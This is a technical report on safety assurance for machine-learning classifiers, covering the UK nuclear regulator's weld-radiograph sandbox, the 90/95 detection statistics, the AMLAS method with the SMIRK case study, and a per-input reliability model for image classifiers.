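In the 2023 pilot, participants doubted that anyone could yet support a numerical reliability claim for an AI component. The second sandbox included an application with a numerical target. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project, finished in March 2026, on two uses of image classification: reading radiographs of welds and characterising radioactive waste. Hall, in *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation*, reports that ONR prioritised uses that licence holders had already explored internally.

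Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station, supplied the weld application. Currently, a radiographer examines each weld image for pores, wormholes (elongated gas cavities) and lack of fusion, where the metal has not joined. A missed defect could eventually let radioactive material leak. Under the proposal, one model would separate cleared images from those with defects, and a second would classify each defect as actionable or acceptable.

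ONR describes the radiographer's remaining work in two ways. In one, the radiographer reviews every film with an actionable defect and periodically checks the cleared ones. In the other, the radiographer only samples the models' decisions. A radiographer who reviews every actionable film can stop a needless repair, so the difference matters for false alarms. It matters much less for missed defects, because in both versions nobody looks at most of the cleared films. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), guidance from a European network for nuclear inspection, states that in such an arrangement the model takes over responsibility for whatever it does not flag.

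### What a 90/95 claim takes

The target is a 90% probability of detecting an actionable defect, at 95% confidence. ONR calls this the current industry standard, and inspectors abbreviate it to 90/95. If a demand is a film that shows an actionable defect, the target is a pfd of 10⁻¹. By the failure-free test rule, the system must detect 29 defects out of 29. If the tester allows one miss, the number of defects rises to 46, since a system that detects only 90% would then pass with probability

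0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 0.048.

ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* explains how the aerospace industry applies this to human inspectors. An inspector who finds all 29 defects passes. One who misses a single defect may be tested on 17 more, and passes by finding all of those, for a total of 45 out of 46. The second round makes the test slightly generous, because it gives weak inspectors another chance. An inspector with a true detection rate of exactly 90% passes in the first round 4.7% of the time and in the second another 2.5% of the time. The real confidence is therefore closer to 93%, unless the tester commits to using all 46 defects from the start.

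The test is also hard for decent classifiers to pass. A classifier that detects 95% of defects has only a 23% chance of finding 29 out of 29, and one that detects 99% has a 75% chance. Developers who want to be fairly sure of passing need a classifier much better than the 90% they intend to claim.

The tester should run each film through both models. If each model achieves 90% on its own and their errors are independent, the pair correctly identifies only 81% of actionable defects.

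Another difficulty is that 90/95 is a single number for several kinds of defect. ASTM requires all 29 defects to be of the same type and size, since the probability of detection differs between types and usually rises with size. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forrest and colleagues (2025) show why this matters. The team, which included researchers from the Alan Turing Institute and Britain's workplace safety regulator, trained a classifier on weld radiographs from an earlier research project and tested it on 246 films.

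| True condition | Films | Films the classifier flagged as defective | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 77 | 5 | 6% |
| Cracking | 64 | 62 | 97% |
| Porosity | 45 | 38 | 84% |
| Lack of penetration | 60 | 60 | 100% |

The classifier flagged 160 of 169 defects across all defect types, which is enough for a 90/95 claim, but its results on porosity alone are not. In a project whose weld defects were mostly pores, the same classifier would have a lower detection rate than the pooled result suggests.

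### How many defects would get through

Suppose a construction project produces 10,000 films and 2% of them (200 films, an illustrative assumption) show an actionable defect. The table shows how many of those 200 would be cleared at three detection rates, and what it would take to demonstrate each rate at 95% confidence.

| Detection rate | Defects missed out of 200 | Test defects needed, all detected | Test defects needed, one missed | Production films needed to supply the all-detected test |
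|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 29 | 46 | 1,450 |
| 99% | 2 | 299 | 473 | 14,950 |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 150,000 |

A classifier that detects 90% of defective films still reduces the proportion that are defective from about one in 50 before sorting to about one in 500 among the films it clears. Since 90/95 is also the standard for current inspections, replacing the radiographer's first reading with the classifier might leave the number of missed defects about the same.

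The last column shows why the target is unlikely to become much stricter soon. Careful manufacturers produce fewer defects, so collecting a test set from their welds takes longer. The developers also need separate defects for training.

### Missed defects and false alarms

The 90/95 target puts no limit on false alarms. Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, point out that calling every inspection opportunity a flaw gives 100% detection. A program that did this would pass the 29-defect test without saving the radiographer any work. NASA therefore also requires tests on unflawed specimens. The guidebook uses a limit of 1% false calls at 95% confidence. Showing this with simple yes-or-no results would take 299 films of sound welds with no false alarms.

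The classifier typically produces a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which the score counts as a defect. Lowering the threshold catches more defects but also flags more sound welds. In the example, suppose one threshold gives 90% detection with 5% false alarms. The radiographer would receive 180 films that show defects and 490 that don't. If a lower threshold gave 99% detection with 20% false alarms, the radiographer would read 2,158 films instead of 670, and the classifier would catch 18 more defects. For nuclear pipework, the extra detections are probably worth the extra reading. The engineers must set the threshold before the final test, because tuning it on the test films would make the result too optimistic.

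Di Francesco and colleagues expressed such trade-offs in money to judge when a model's risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the standard in UK safety law. They compared having a person read every film, letting the classifier decide alone, and a hybrid in which a person checks only the films where the classifier reports cracking or lack of penetration. They assumed that the person never makes a mistake. If the three defect types are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest once about 84.5% of welds are sound. With 2% of welds defective, their figures imply that the hybrid costs about £113 per film and having a person read every film costs £380. The result depends heavily on the cost of a failure, which averages about £97,500 in their model for the worst type of defect. At nine times that cost, having a person read every film would be cheaper, and a leak of radioactive material could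 easily be that expensive.

Nobody can yet make this comparison for the nuclear weld classifier. ONR reports that the developers trained and tested the models on images of each defect type, with no "normal" images in either set. Such a test can estimate how many defects the system misses, but it can't estimate the false-alarm rate on sound films or show that the first model distinguishes sound welds from defective ones, which is that model's only task. The models may have learned what sound metal looks like from the area around each defect, but only a test on defect-free films would show whether they did.

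ENIQ asks for representative non-flaws as well as flaws, and recommends monitoring the false-call rate in service. Sound welds far outnumber defective ones, so if new films differ from the training data, the first sign will probably be extra false calls. If the original test included no films of sound welds, the operator has no baseline for detecting that increase.

### Scarce, synthetic and borrowed images

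Developers can't make up for a shortage of defects by reusing the ones they have. Ten rotated or brightened copies of a film, for example, still show only one defect. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) had five people each inspect a set of simulated weld X-rays twice. The X-rays contained 105 cracks, and differences between the cracks caused more of the variation in results than differences between the inspectors. The researchers warn that four inspectors who each examine 100 flaws provide less information than one inspector who examines 400.

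Xia and colleagues argue that properly validated physics-based simulation can replace much of the costly work with physical specimens. They also report that turning a tight crack by a few degrees relative to the X-ray beam can completely remove its contrast in a radiograph. If the weld project's test set contains only defects that radiographers noticed on film, it will leave out such cracks. A classifier that finds 90% of the defects in the test set could therefore find a smaller share of all the defects in the welds.

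Images from generative models follow the physics less closely. For X-ray scans of 3D-printed metal, *XCT-SAM* (2026) found that real test images formed clusters far from the synthetic training images. For surface defects on industrial parts, *SynSur* (Kühn and Pommeranz, 2026) found that adding synthetic images to real ones could improve a detector, but synthetic images alone did not replace real data. *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection Under Data Scarcity* (Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic defects to check a detector for turbine parts. The detector performed well overall but struggled with the mildest defects.

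None of these experiments used nuclear welds, but they suggest treating synthetic images differently in training and in testing. If synthetic training images are poor, a test on real defects should reveal the problem. There is no such safeguard if the test defects are synthetic too. Detecting 29 synthetic defects out of 29 supports a 90/95 claim about synthetic defects, but someone must still show that the classifier does as well on real ones.

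Borrowing images from another project has a similar weakness. At the launch meeting, ONR presented a lesson from the 2023 pilot, which was to assume that existing training data is no longer adequate when a system moves to a new operation. Films of submarine welds may therefore be a poor substitute for films from Hinkley Point C.

### The process evidence the case would need

The sandbox participants built a mock assurance case around three claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system initially meets them, and it will continue to meet them. They also looked at AMLAS, a method for arguing from each stage of a model's development. A 90/95 test supports only part of the second of the three claims. The rest of the case would need at least the following kinds of process evidence.

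- **Requirements.** The operator must define an actionable defect by type and size, and set a limit on false alarms as well as misses. ONR warns that when requirements are incomplete, the risk assessment has no clear reference point.
- **Data.** Records should show where the films came from, who labelled them and which defects are missing. ENIQ also wants the developers to disclose any synthetic data and keep the final qualification set independent of the training set.
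- **Development.** The developers are building the weld system in-house, which should make it easier to obtain the data and design records than from an outside vendor. But in-house developers are not independent. ENIQ recommends a blind trial, in which the developers have no advance information about the test data.
- **Competence.** The team needs people who understand machine learning and people who understand welds. Radiographers need to know how the classifier fails, and the operator needs a plan for preserving their skills once they read far fewer films.
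- **Change.** The models are frozen after training, but X-ray equipment and welding methods may change. ONR does not expect complete revalidation after every change, so the operator needs a procedure for deciding how much to repeat.

European inspection practice already combines the two kinds of evidence. ENIQ expects a written technical justification and practical trials, and its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) now lists the machine-learning guidance among its recommended practices. In a conventional qualification, testing a few especially difficult flaws may be enough, because physical reasoning extends the result to easier ones. ENIQ expects the case for a learned system to rely more on experiments. A flaw that is physically easy to detect may still be a worst case for a neural network if the training data contained few like it.

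At least one learned system has passed qualification. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT) reports that machine learning has evaluated data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection at Sweden's Ringhals nuclear plant.

### What sampling and other protection add

Sampling catches few of the missed defects directly. A radiographer who rereads a random 5% of the cleared films without error would find, on average, one of the 20 missed defects. Finding half of them would require rereading half the cleared films, which would defeat much of the purpose of using a classifier.

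The sample is more valuable as a warning. Suppose new X-ray equipment cuts the detection rate to 50%, so that 100 defects reach the cleared films. The chance that a 5% sample contains none of them is about 0.6%, compared with 36% when there are only 20. Finding several defects in the sample would give the operator reason to stop and have people reread the earlier films. This helps only if the operator can still reach and repair the welds.

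A separate inspection of every weld reduces the detection rate that must be claimed for the classifier much more. Suppose the project can tolerate two defective welds among the 10,000. With no other check, the classifier must detect 99% of defects, and demonstrating this takes 299 test defects. If an ultrasonic inspection independently finds 90% of the defects the classifier misses, the classifier needs to detect only 90%, which takes 29 test defects to demonstrate. If the project can tolerate 20 defective welds, the ultrasonic inspection is enough on its own, and the project could follow the 2023 pilot's advice and assume in its safety case that the classifier always fails.

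This arithmetic requires the two checks to miss different defects. Ultrasound might find a crack that left no contrast on the film, but a second neural network reading the same film could not. ONR describes the weld application as part of several independent levels of protection, all of which would have to fail before harm occurred. The project's funding proposal, ONR's *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), had already suggested independent safeguards as a criterion for whether an AI application is ready.

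### Two uses in waste management

The waste applications have looser targets. In one, a model identifies particular items so that operators can separate intermediate-level from low-level waste. It currently detects about 80% of them, while the existing manual process of human inspection and gamma checks has made no errors in assigning waste. A separate, non-AI gamma detector would verify the radioactivity of the items the model identifies.

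The protection this provides depends on which items the model is meant to identify. If it picks low-level items out of intermediate-level waste, an item it misses stays under the stricter controls, which is expensive but safe. If it picks out intermediate-level items, an item it misses may go to the wrong store, and a detector that checks only the identified items won't catch it.

In the other application, a model analyses video of falling drops of sludge, estimates how runny the sludge is, and advises an operator how far to fill a storage skip. The preliminary target is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. About 90% of sets would meet the target if each result were independent and 80% accurate, but results for drops from one batch under one camera are unlikely to be independent. The target also has no confidence level. The developers have not yet created the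 training data. Qualified staff would make the final decision on filling the skip, so the safety case may not need to claim much for the model.

### What the regulators concluded

Working from limited information, ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation. It added that whether the applications can meet safety and environmental requirements depends on their detailed design, the context of use and the assurance built into each system. ONR reports the weld classifier's 90/95 target but no test result against it.

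The findings are not a formal regulatory position. An independent regulatory team would assess any real application, and the sandbox does not bind its decision. ONR plans to review progress on the applications with its partners in early 2027.

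## AMLAS: an argument built from the stages of development

The weld project's participants considered AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, as a way to organise their process evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the development of a learned component into six stages and gives each a short safety argument. Together, these arguments form the component's safety case. The method mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service, such as the weld classifier.

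Each argument starts as a pattern, a template with blanks that developers fill in for their own system. The York team draws its patterns in Goal Structuring Notation, the main alternative to CAE. In this notation, a "goal" is a claim, a "strategy" is an argument and a "solution" is a piece of evidence. The notation also has boxes for context and assumptions.

| Stage | Claim | How the pattern supports the claim | Main evidence |
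|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies its share of the system's safety requirements in a defined environment | Splits the claim into development and deployment | Descriptions of the system, component and environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | The model's own requirements preserve the intent of the component's, and the model meets them | Treats performance and robustness separately | Expert reviews or simulations of the requirements |
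| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Argues that the data requirements are adequate, then that the data meet them | Justification report, log of how the team produced the data, validation results |
| 4. Model learning | The development of the model is sufficient | Combines internal test results with reasons for the choice of model, parameters and process | Development log, internal test results |
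| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data that its developers have not used | Combines tests with mathematical proof where feasible, and argues that the testers were independent | Verification results, justification of the test data |
| 6. Deployment | The component still satisfies its requirements inside the real system | Combines platform checks, integration tests and monitoring in service | Log of deployment assumptions, validation report, integration test results |

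The top claim depends on an explicit assumption that the system's safety engineers identified the right requirements for the component. Hawkins and colleagues treat acceptable risk targets as an input to the method. If the engineers allow too many failures, the AMLAS case can be complete and correct even though the vehicle is unsafe.

### One requirement, followed through the stages

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a camera-based detector that must recognise stop signs for a self-driving car.

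In the scoping stage, the engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They use this limit and the number of signs the car will meet over that distance to calculate an acceptable probability of missing any one sign, which is a pfd. The detector processes single video frames, so they convert this figure into a requirement per frame. The conversion depends on the frame rate, how the car combines detections and its stopping distance. The resulting requirement, SR1, is that the detector shall correctly detect any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections to less than 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres.

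The conversion makes it harder to recover the pfd. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, so at ten frames a second it records about 58 frames of each sign. One detector might recognise every sign in 95% of its frames, and the car would almost never miss a sign. Another might recognise 19 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none. "Any stop sign" suggests that each sign must reach 95%, and the second detector fails that requirement. But a test that pools the frames from all signs would give both detectors the same score.

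In the requirements stage, the developers restate SR1 using mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure for object detectors. It combines the share of signs found, the share of detections that are correct, and how closely the boxes drawn around the signs match the true boxes. The restated requirement, MLR1, is an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs. MLR2 extends this requirement to specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

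The developers must then justify the claim that MLR1 preserves the intent of SR1, which would be difficult here. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the signs with accurate boxes and no false detections, but never finds the other 10%. Its mAP is about 0.90, so it meets MLR1 while violating SR1. Paterson and colleagues do say that developers must show that the threshold satisfies all the original requirements, and developers who honestly try should find the problem.

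In the data stage, AMLAS requires four properties of the data.

- **Relevance** means that the data resemble what the component will meet in service. The example's images come from Germany, so the team must remove signs that UK roads don't have. It must also argue that the camera that took them is comparable to the car's.
- **Completeness** means that the data cover all the conditions in the robustness requirement. The team has too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.
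- **Accuracy** concerns measurement and labelling. The team trains the people who draw the boxes, and checks a random sample of their work.
- **Balance** means enough examples of every class. The team merges several rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs.

Completeness can require a very large number of images. The six features in MLR2 have three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations, though not all of them are realistic. By the failure-free rule, showing a miss rate of at most 5% in one combination takes 59 images without a miss. Doing so for every combination would take about 102,000 images.

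Balance also makes the data less representative of the operational profile, because the example requires equal numbers of every sign in the highway code, while real roads have far more speed limit signs than wildlife warnings.

The team divides the images into three sets. The developers train and tune the model on the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data. A separate team holds the verification data.

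In the learning stage, the developers choose YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and start from a network trained for an autonomous truck. They record each choice and the reason for it in the development log. They then train many candidates and select one with a good balance between missed signs and false detections.

### Why developers must not see the verification data

When developers select the best of many candidates by internal test results, the winner's result is too optimistic. Suppose 20 candidates each miss 6% of signs, and the developers test each on 500 images. If chance affects each result independently, the best candidate will appear to miss only about 4%. It would pass a 5% limit even though all 20 candidates exceed it. It would probably fail the same limit when tested on fresh images.

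*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, a forerunner of AMLAS, therefore recommends withholding the verification data from the developers until they have a final model. This prevents data leakage, in which information from the test set influences training and inflates the results. The independent team also searches for rare and difficult cases. If the developers knew which cases the team had chosen, they could train the model to handle those without improving it on similar ones.

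The protection weakens each time a model fails. Once the developers know which images caused the failure and retrain the model on similar ones, those images are no longer a fresh test.

For the stop-sign detector, the verification team adds images such as obscured signs in fog and low light. It also thickens artificial fog until the detector violates MLR1, which happens at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the paper's illustrative plot. If the car will never drive in fog that thick, the team can claim that the detector is robust to fog. For some networks, a mathematical proof can show that small changes to an image won't change the network's output, but these proof methods don't yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

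In the deployment stage, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the network's weights at lower precision. The team repeats the verification tests on the car's hardware to show that the detector still meets SR1 and the other two original requirements. It also plans how to monitor the detector in service. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs. These include inputs from outside the intended environment, such as a Chinese sign shown to a European car, and inputs from within it that are too rare in the training data for the model to learn.

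### SMIRK: a complete published case

The stop-sign example has no measured results, but a Swedish collaboration between industry and academia published a full set. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. The engineering is now dated, but the team released the software, the data and the entire safety case.

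SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car will hit within four seconds. A YOLO network then determines from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly filter, rejects images unlike the training data so that the car doesn't brake for objects such as traffic cones. The simulated world is a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this simple setting, the safety case needed all 34 artefacts that AMLAS prescribes.

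The simulator had eight human figures. The team used three for development and two for internal tests, and reserved a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker for verification. Engineers who had not worked on the model ran the verification on 208,884 images.

| Measure | Limit applied | Internal test, with filter | Verification, without filter | Verification, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
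| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the filter, the detector exceeded the limit on false detections. The filter brought them within the limit and seemed to do little harm in the internal tests, where misses within 50 metres rose only from 173 images to 193. On the three figures the developers had not used, misses rose from 165 images to 2,927. The miss rate was therefore ten times higher in the independent test than in the developers' own test.

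Most of the extra misses involved one figure, the road worker. The paper reports that, within 50 metres, the filter added 2,546 misses for the road worker, 203 for the child and 13 for the businesswoman. The data set contains the same scenarios for each figure, so the road worker should appear in roughly 31,000 of the 92,592 images at that range, and SMIRK missed him in about 8% of them. The pooled rate of 3.2% is well within the 7% limit, but the road worker's rate exceeds it. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, but not for the road worker.

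The requirement on sequences also differs from the limit used to test it. Under the written requirement, 99% of five-frame sequences must contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may fail, but the team tested against a limit of 3%. The observed failure rate of 2.3% meets that limit but violates the written requirement. The independent verification nevertheless concluded that SMIRK met every requirement.

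The team then ran the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked without delay in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Both collisions count as passes because the requirement was only to start braking. In tests designed to provoke false braking, SMIRK never braked for a cone, cube or other simple shape.

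### What the finished case claims

Borg and colleagues' evidence shows only that the learned component met certain numerical limits on certain images, but they conclude that this is enough to show that the component is safe in its intended environment. They took the 93% limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it worked for SMIRK, rather than deriving it from an acceptable number of injuries.

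The miss rate of 3.2% isn't a pfd either, because it is per image, while a demand on SMIRK is an encounter with a pedestrian. Once the filter has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, even if the object is a pedestrian. The team generated the images from a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances without estimating how often each combination occurs on real roads, so the images also don't follow an operational profile.

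The 25 scenarios are closer to demands, but the team chose them to cover every pair of conditions, not as a random sample of real encounters. If they had been a random sample, 25 successes would have supported a claim, at 95% confidence, that SMIRK fails to brake in at most 11% of encounters.

Paterson and colleagues deliberately distinguish AMLAS's safety claims from reliability claims, because safety depends on the system and its surroundings. This is reasonable, but a system-level case that multiplies failure probabilities still needs one for the learned component. AMLAS can provide it only if the developers state a requirement as a probability of failure and test the component against it on a large enough sample from the operational profile.

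A York paper, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to this with the example of a wildfire alert service that must identify 95% of the active fires its satellite captures. This limit applies per fire and is equivalent to a pfd of 5 × 10⁻². Testing on 59 representative fires without a miss would support it at 95% confidence. The usual AMLAS verification set would not be suitable because it should contain more hard cases than the system will normally meet. The developers would need a second, representative test set, or a model that estimates reliability from an operational profile, as in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021).

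### Does a good process make a reliable model?

One objection to AMLAS is that a team can follow every stage carefully and still produce an unreliable model. This objection is stronger for learned models than for ordinary software. Good development can raise what Littlewood and Strigini call the probability of perfection, but nobody expects the stop-sign detector to be perfect, since its requirements allow it to fail in 5% of frames. Training is also partly random, so the same process produces a different model each time.

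One reply is that a test result is believable only if the process behind it was sound. SMIRK supports this well. The developers' own test gave a miss rate of 0.31% and the independent test gave 3.2%, and a reader needs the records of who used which figures to know which result to trust. The developers also kept frames from the same video together when they split their data into training and validation sets. Otherwise, nearly identical images would have appeared in both sets and made the validation results look better than they should.

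Defenders of process evidence also argue that it reveals errors that testing misses. *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims* (Allsopp, McCloskey and colleagues, 2020) models the development life cycle to identify systematically where hazardous errors could enter, and proposes controls for them. The paper shows how a process might catch errors, but not how many it catches in practice.

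Habli and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of vasopressors, which are among the main drugs for sepsis, can seriously harm a patient. The researchers had identified this hazard, so they checked how often the model recommended such changes and found that it did in 35% of 2,160 cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. Guided by AMLAS, they penalised large changes during training, and the retrained model recommended them in 8% of cases.

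A test of the model's overall performance might never have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by testing, but they used the hazard analysis to decide what to count. The retrained model still recommended large changes more than twice as often as clinicians did. The figures also come from past cases, so they don't show that patients came to less harm.

However, SMIRK's team produced every artefact AMLAS prescribes but still tested one requirement against the wrong limit and reported no separate check for the road worker. The process did not catch either problem. Outsiders can find both because the team published its results in detail, which is a benefit of a safety case.

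Habli and colleagues acknowledge the broader criticism that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating. They say that industries adopt safety cases because the approach looks sensible, and that it can degenerate into paperwork. The review that followed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft highlighted this danger. Paterson and colleagues are evaluating AMLAS through further case studies, which they expect to show whether it is feasible and produces a clear safety case. Showing that AMLAS makes models more reliable would require comparing failure rates between models developed with and without it, which none of these works does.

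Process evidence is therefore much better justified as support for test results than as a predictor of reliability. A good AMLAS case should make an assessor more willing to believe a measured miss rate, but it gives no reason to assume a lower rate.

### AMLAS within the BIG argument

The York group has since placed AMLAS inside a larger safety case. Habli and colleagues call it the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and it has three levels. The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. The middle level is a system argument covering hazards, backup components, monitoring and human oversight. AMLAS is at the lowest level, as the pattern for models trained for a specific purpose. General-purpose models, such as large language models, have a separate, still preliminary pattern at the same level. Developers who adapt a general-purpose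 model to a specific task can link the two arguments.

In this structure, the system argument has to justify the safety requirements that an AMLAS case takes as given, which are its main assumption. It can also make the requirements on the learned component less demanding when other components provide redundancy, as Hawkins and colleagues allow.

By 2025, developers had applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, and it had supported guidance from England's National Health Service and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Paterson and colleagues also describe its use on a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, the team discovered that the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard its original analysis had missed. The team then returned to the hazard analysis behind stage 1.

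Paterson and colleagues say it is still an open question how to define precise metrics for a model's safety requirements, the step that causes trouble in the stop-sign example. They also leave open how to justify the four data properties from a safety perspective, and how to monitor whether the requirements and the verification evidence remain valid throughout a system's life.

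## A reliability model for image classifiers, tried on an underwater robot

An AMLAS case shows that a model met certain limits on a test set, but a system-level safety case may still need a probability of failure in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, by Yi Dong, Wei Huang and colleagues, first released in 2021 and published in 2023, proposes a way to estimate this probability for a trained classifier. The method combines the operational profile with evidence about how easily small changes to an image make the network err. It estimates the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), which is the chance that the classifier gives a wrong answer on the next input in use. The pmi is a pfd in which each input counts as a demand.

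Ordinary robustness tests can't provide this number because they don't check whether the classifier is correct. A classifier that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust, because no small change to a picture alters its label, but it mislabels every cat. Dong and colleagues therefore count a label as robust only if it is also correct.

### Adding up small regions

The model treats each input as a point in a space with one dimension for every number in the input. It divides this space into small cells and then takes four steps.

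1. **Choose the size of the cells.** Every input in a cell should have the same correct label. Earlier research on image datasets had found that pictures of different things are always at least a certain distance apart. The team estimates this distance from labelled data and makes the cells smaller.
2. **Estimate how often each cell occurs in use.** Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on each collected data point and adds up the bumps. This step needs no labels.
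3. **Estimate how often the classifier errs within each cell.** A program draws random inputs from the cell and counts the answers that differ from the cell's correct label. That label comes from the labelled data in the cell. If the cell has none, the majority of the network's own answers decides. If the cell contains data with conflicting labels, the model assumes an error rate of 1.
4. **Multiply and add.** If Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the error rate within that cell, then

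pmi = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Here is an invented example for a robot that photographs underwater pipes. Real cells would be far smaller and more numerous.

| Cell | Probability in use | Error rate within the cell | Contribution to pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe in clear water | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Pipe in cloudy water | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Pipe half buried in silt | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0100 |
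| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0132 |

The silt cell accounts for 5% of the inputs but three quarters of the errors. If the robot moves to a site where silt makes up 20% of the inputs and clear water 55%, the pmi rises to 0.043. Engineers can calculate this new value without retesting the network, provided the error rate within each cell stays the same. This method at least partly addresses Littlewood and Strigini's warning about applying test results from one environment to another.

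### How the uncertainty carries through

Both factors in each product are estimates. The model combines their variances as follows, where E is an expected value and V a variance:

V[pmi] = Σ ( E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[Opᵢ] ).

The variance of a cell's error rate depends on how many inputs the program drew from it. The team finds the variance of a cell's probability by repeatedly resampling the data and refitting the density. It then treats the pmi as normally distributed, so the upper bound at 97.5% confidence is the mean plus 1.96 standard deviations.

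Suppose the program draws 1,000 inputs from each cell in the example, and the probabilities of the three cells have standard deviations of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. The pmi then has a standard deviation of about 0.0024 and an upper bound of about 0.018. Over 70% of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often silt occurs, so observing the site for longer would help more than testing the network further.

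The formula assumes that all the estimates are independent. The cell probabilities can't be quite independent, since they must add up to one. More seriously, a single wrong assumption, for example about lighting, could bias thousands of cells in the same direction. The formula would treat those biases as separate random errors that mostly cancel out. Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify in practice, but note that other reliability models assume it too. They expect Bayesian methods to relax the assumption.

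### A shortcut for images

Real images have too many cells to examine. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image. Dividing each pixel's brightness into just four bands gives about 10⁴⁷² cells.

For images, the team therefore trains a second network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each picture into a few numbers (eight for MNIST). It estimates the density in this compressed space and gives each collected picture a weight wᵢ equal to its estimated probability. It then picks k pictures at random, reconstructs each from its compressed form, and measures the error rate λᵢ in a small region of pixel space around it. The pmi is the weighted average Σwᵢλᵢ / Σwᵢ. The variance now reflects only the random choice of pictures, because the team assumes the other uncertainties are negligible.

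As published, this estimator appears to count the operational profile twice. The model assumes that the collected pictures already follow the profile, so random sampling already picks common inputs more often, and the weights then make them count for more again. Suppose common pictures make up 90% of the collection and rare ones 10%, and both kinds fill regions of equal size. After weighting, the rare pictures count for about 1% of the result instead of 10%. If the network does worse on rare inputs, the estimated pmi will be too low.

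### Results on benchmark data

The team tried the model on three artificial datasets of points in a square and on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). On the image collections, it compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that a program has altered to provoke errors.

| Data | Training | Error on an ordinary test set | Estimated pmi |
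|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | Ordinary | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | Ordinary | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | Ordinary | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

Dong and colleagues consider the pmi more informative than the test error because it reflects both robustness and the profile. They sum this up in the conceptual equation "reliability = generalisability × robustness". If generalisability means accuracy on new data, the equation implies that reliability cannot exceed test accuracy. In six of the seven rows, however, the estimated pmi is lower than the test error.

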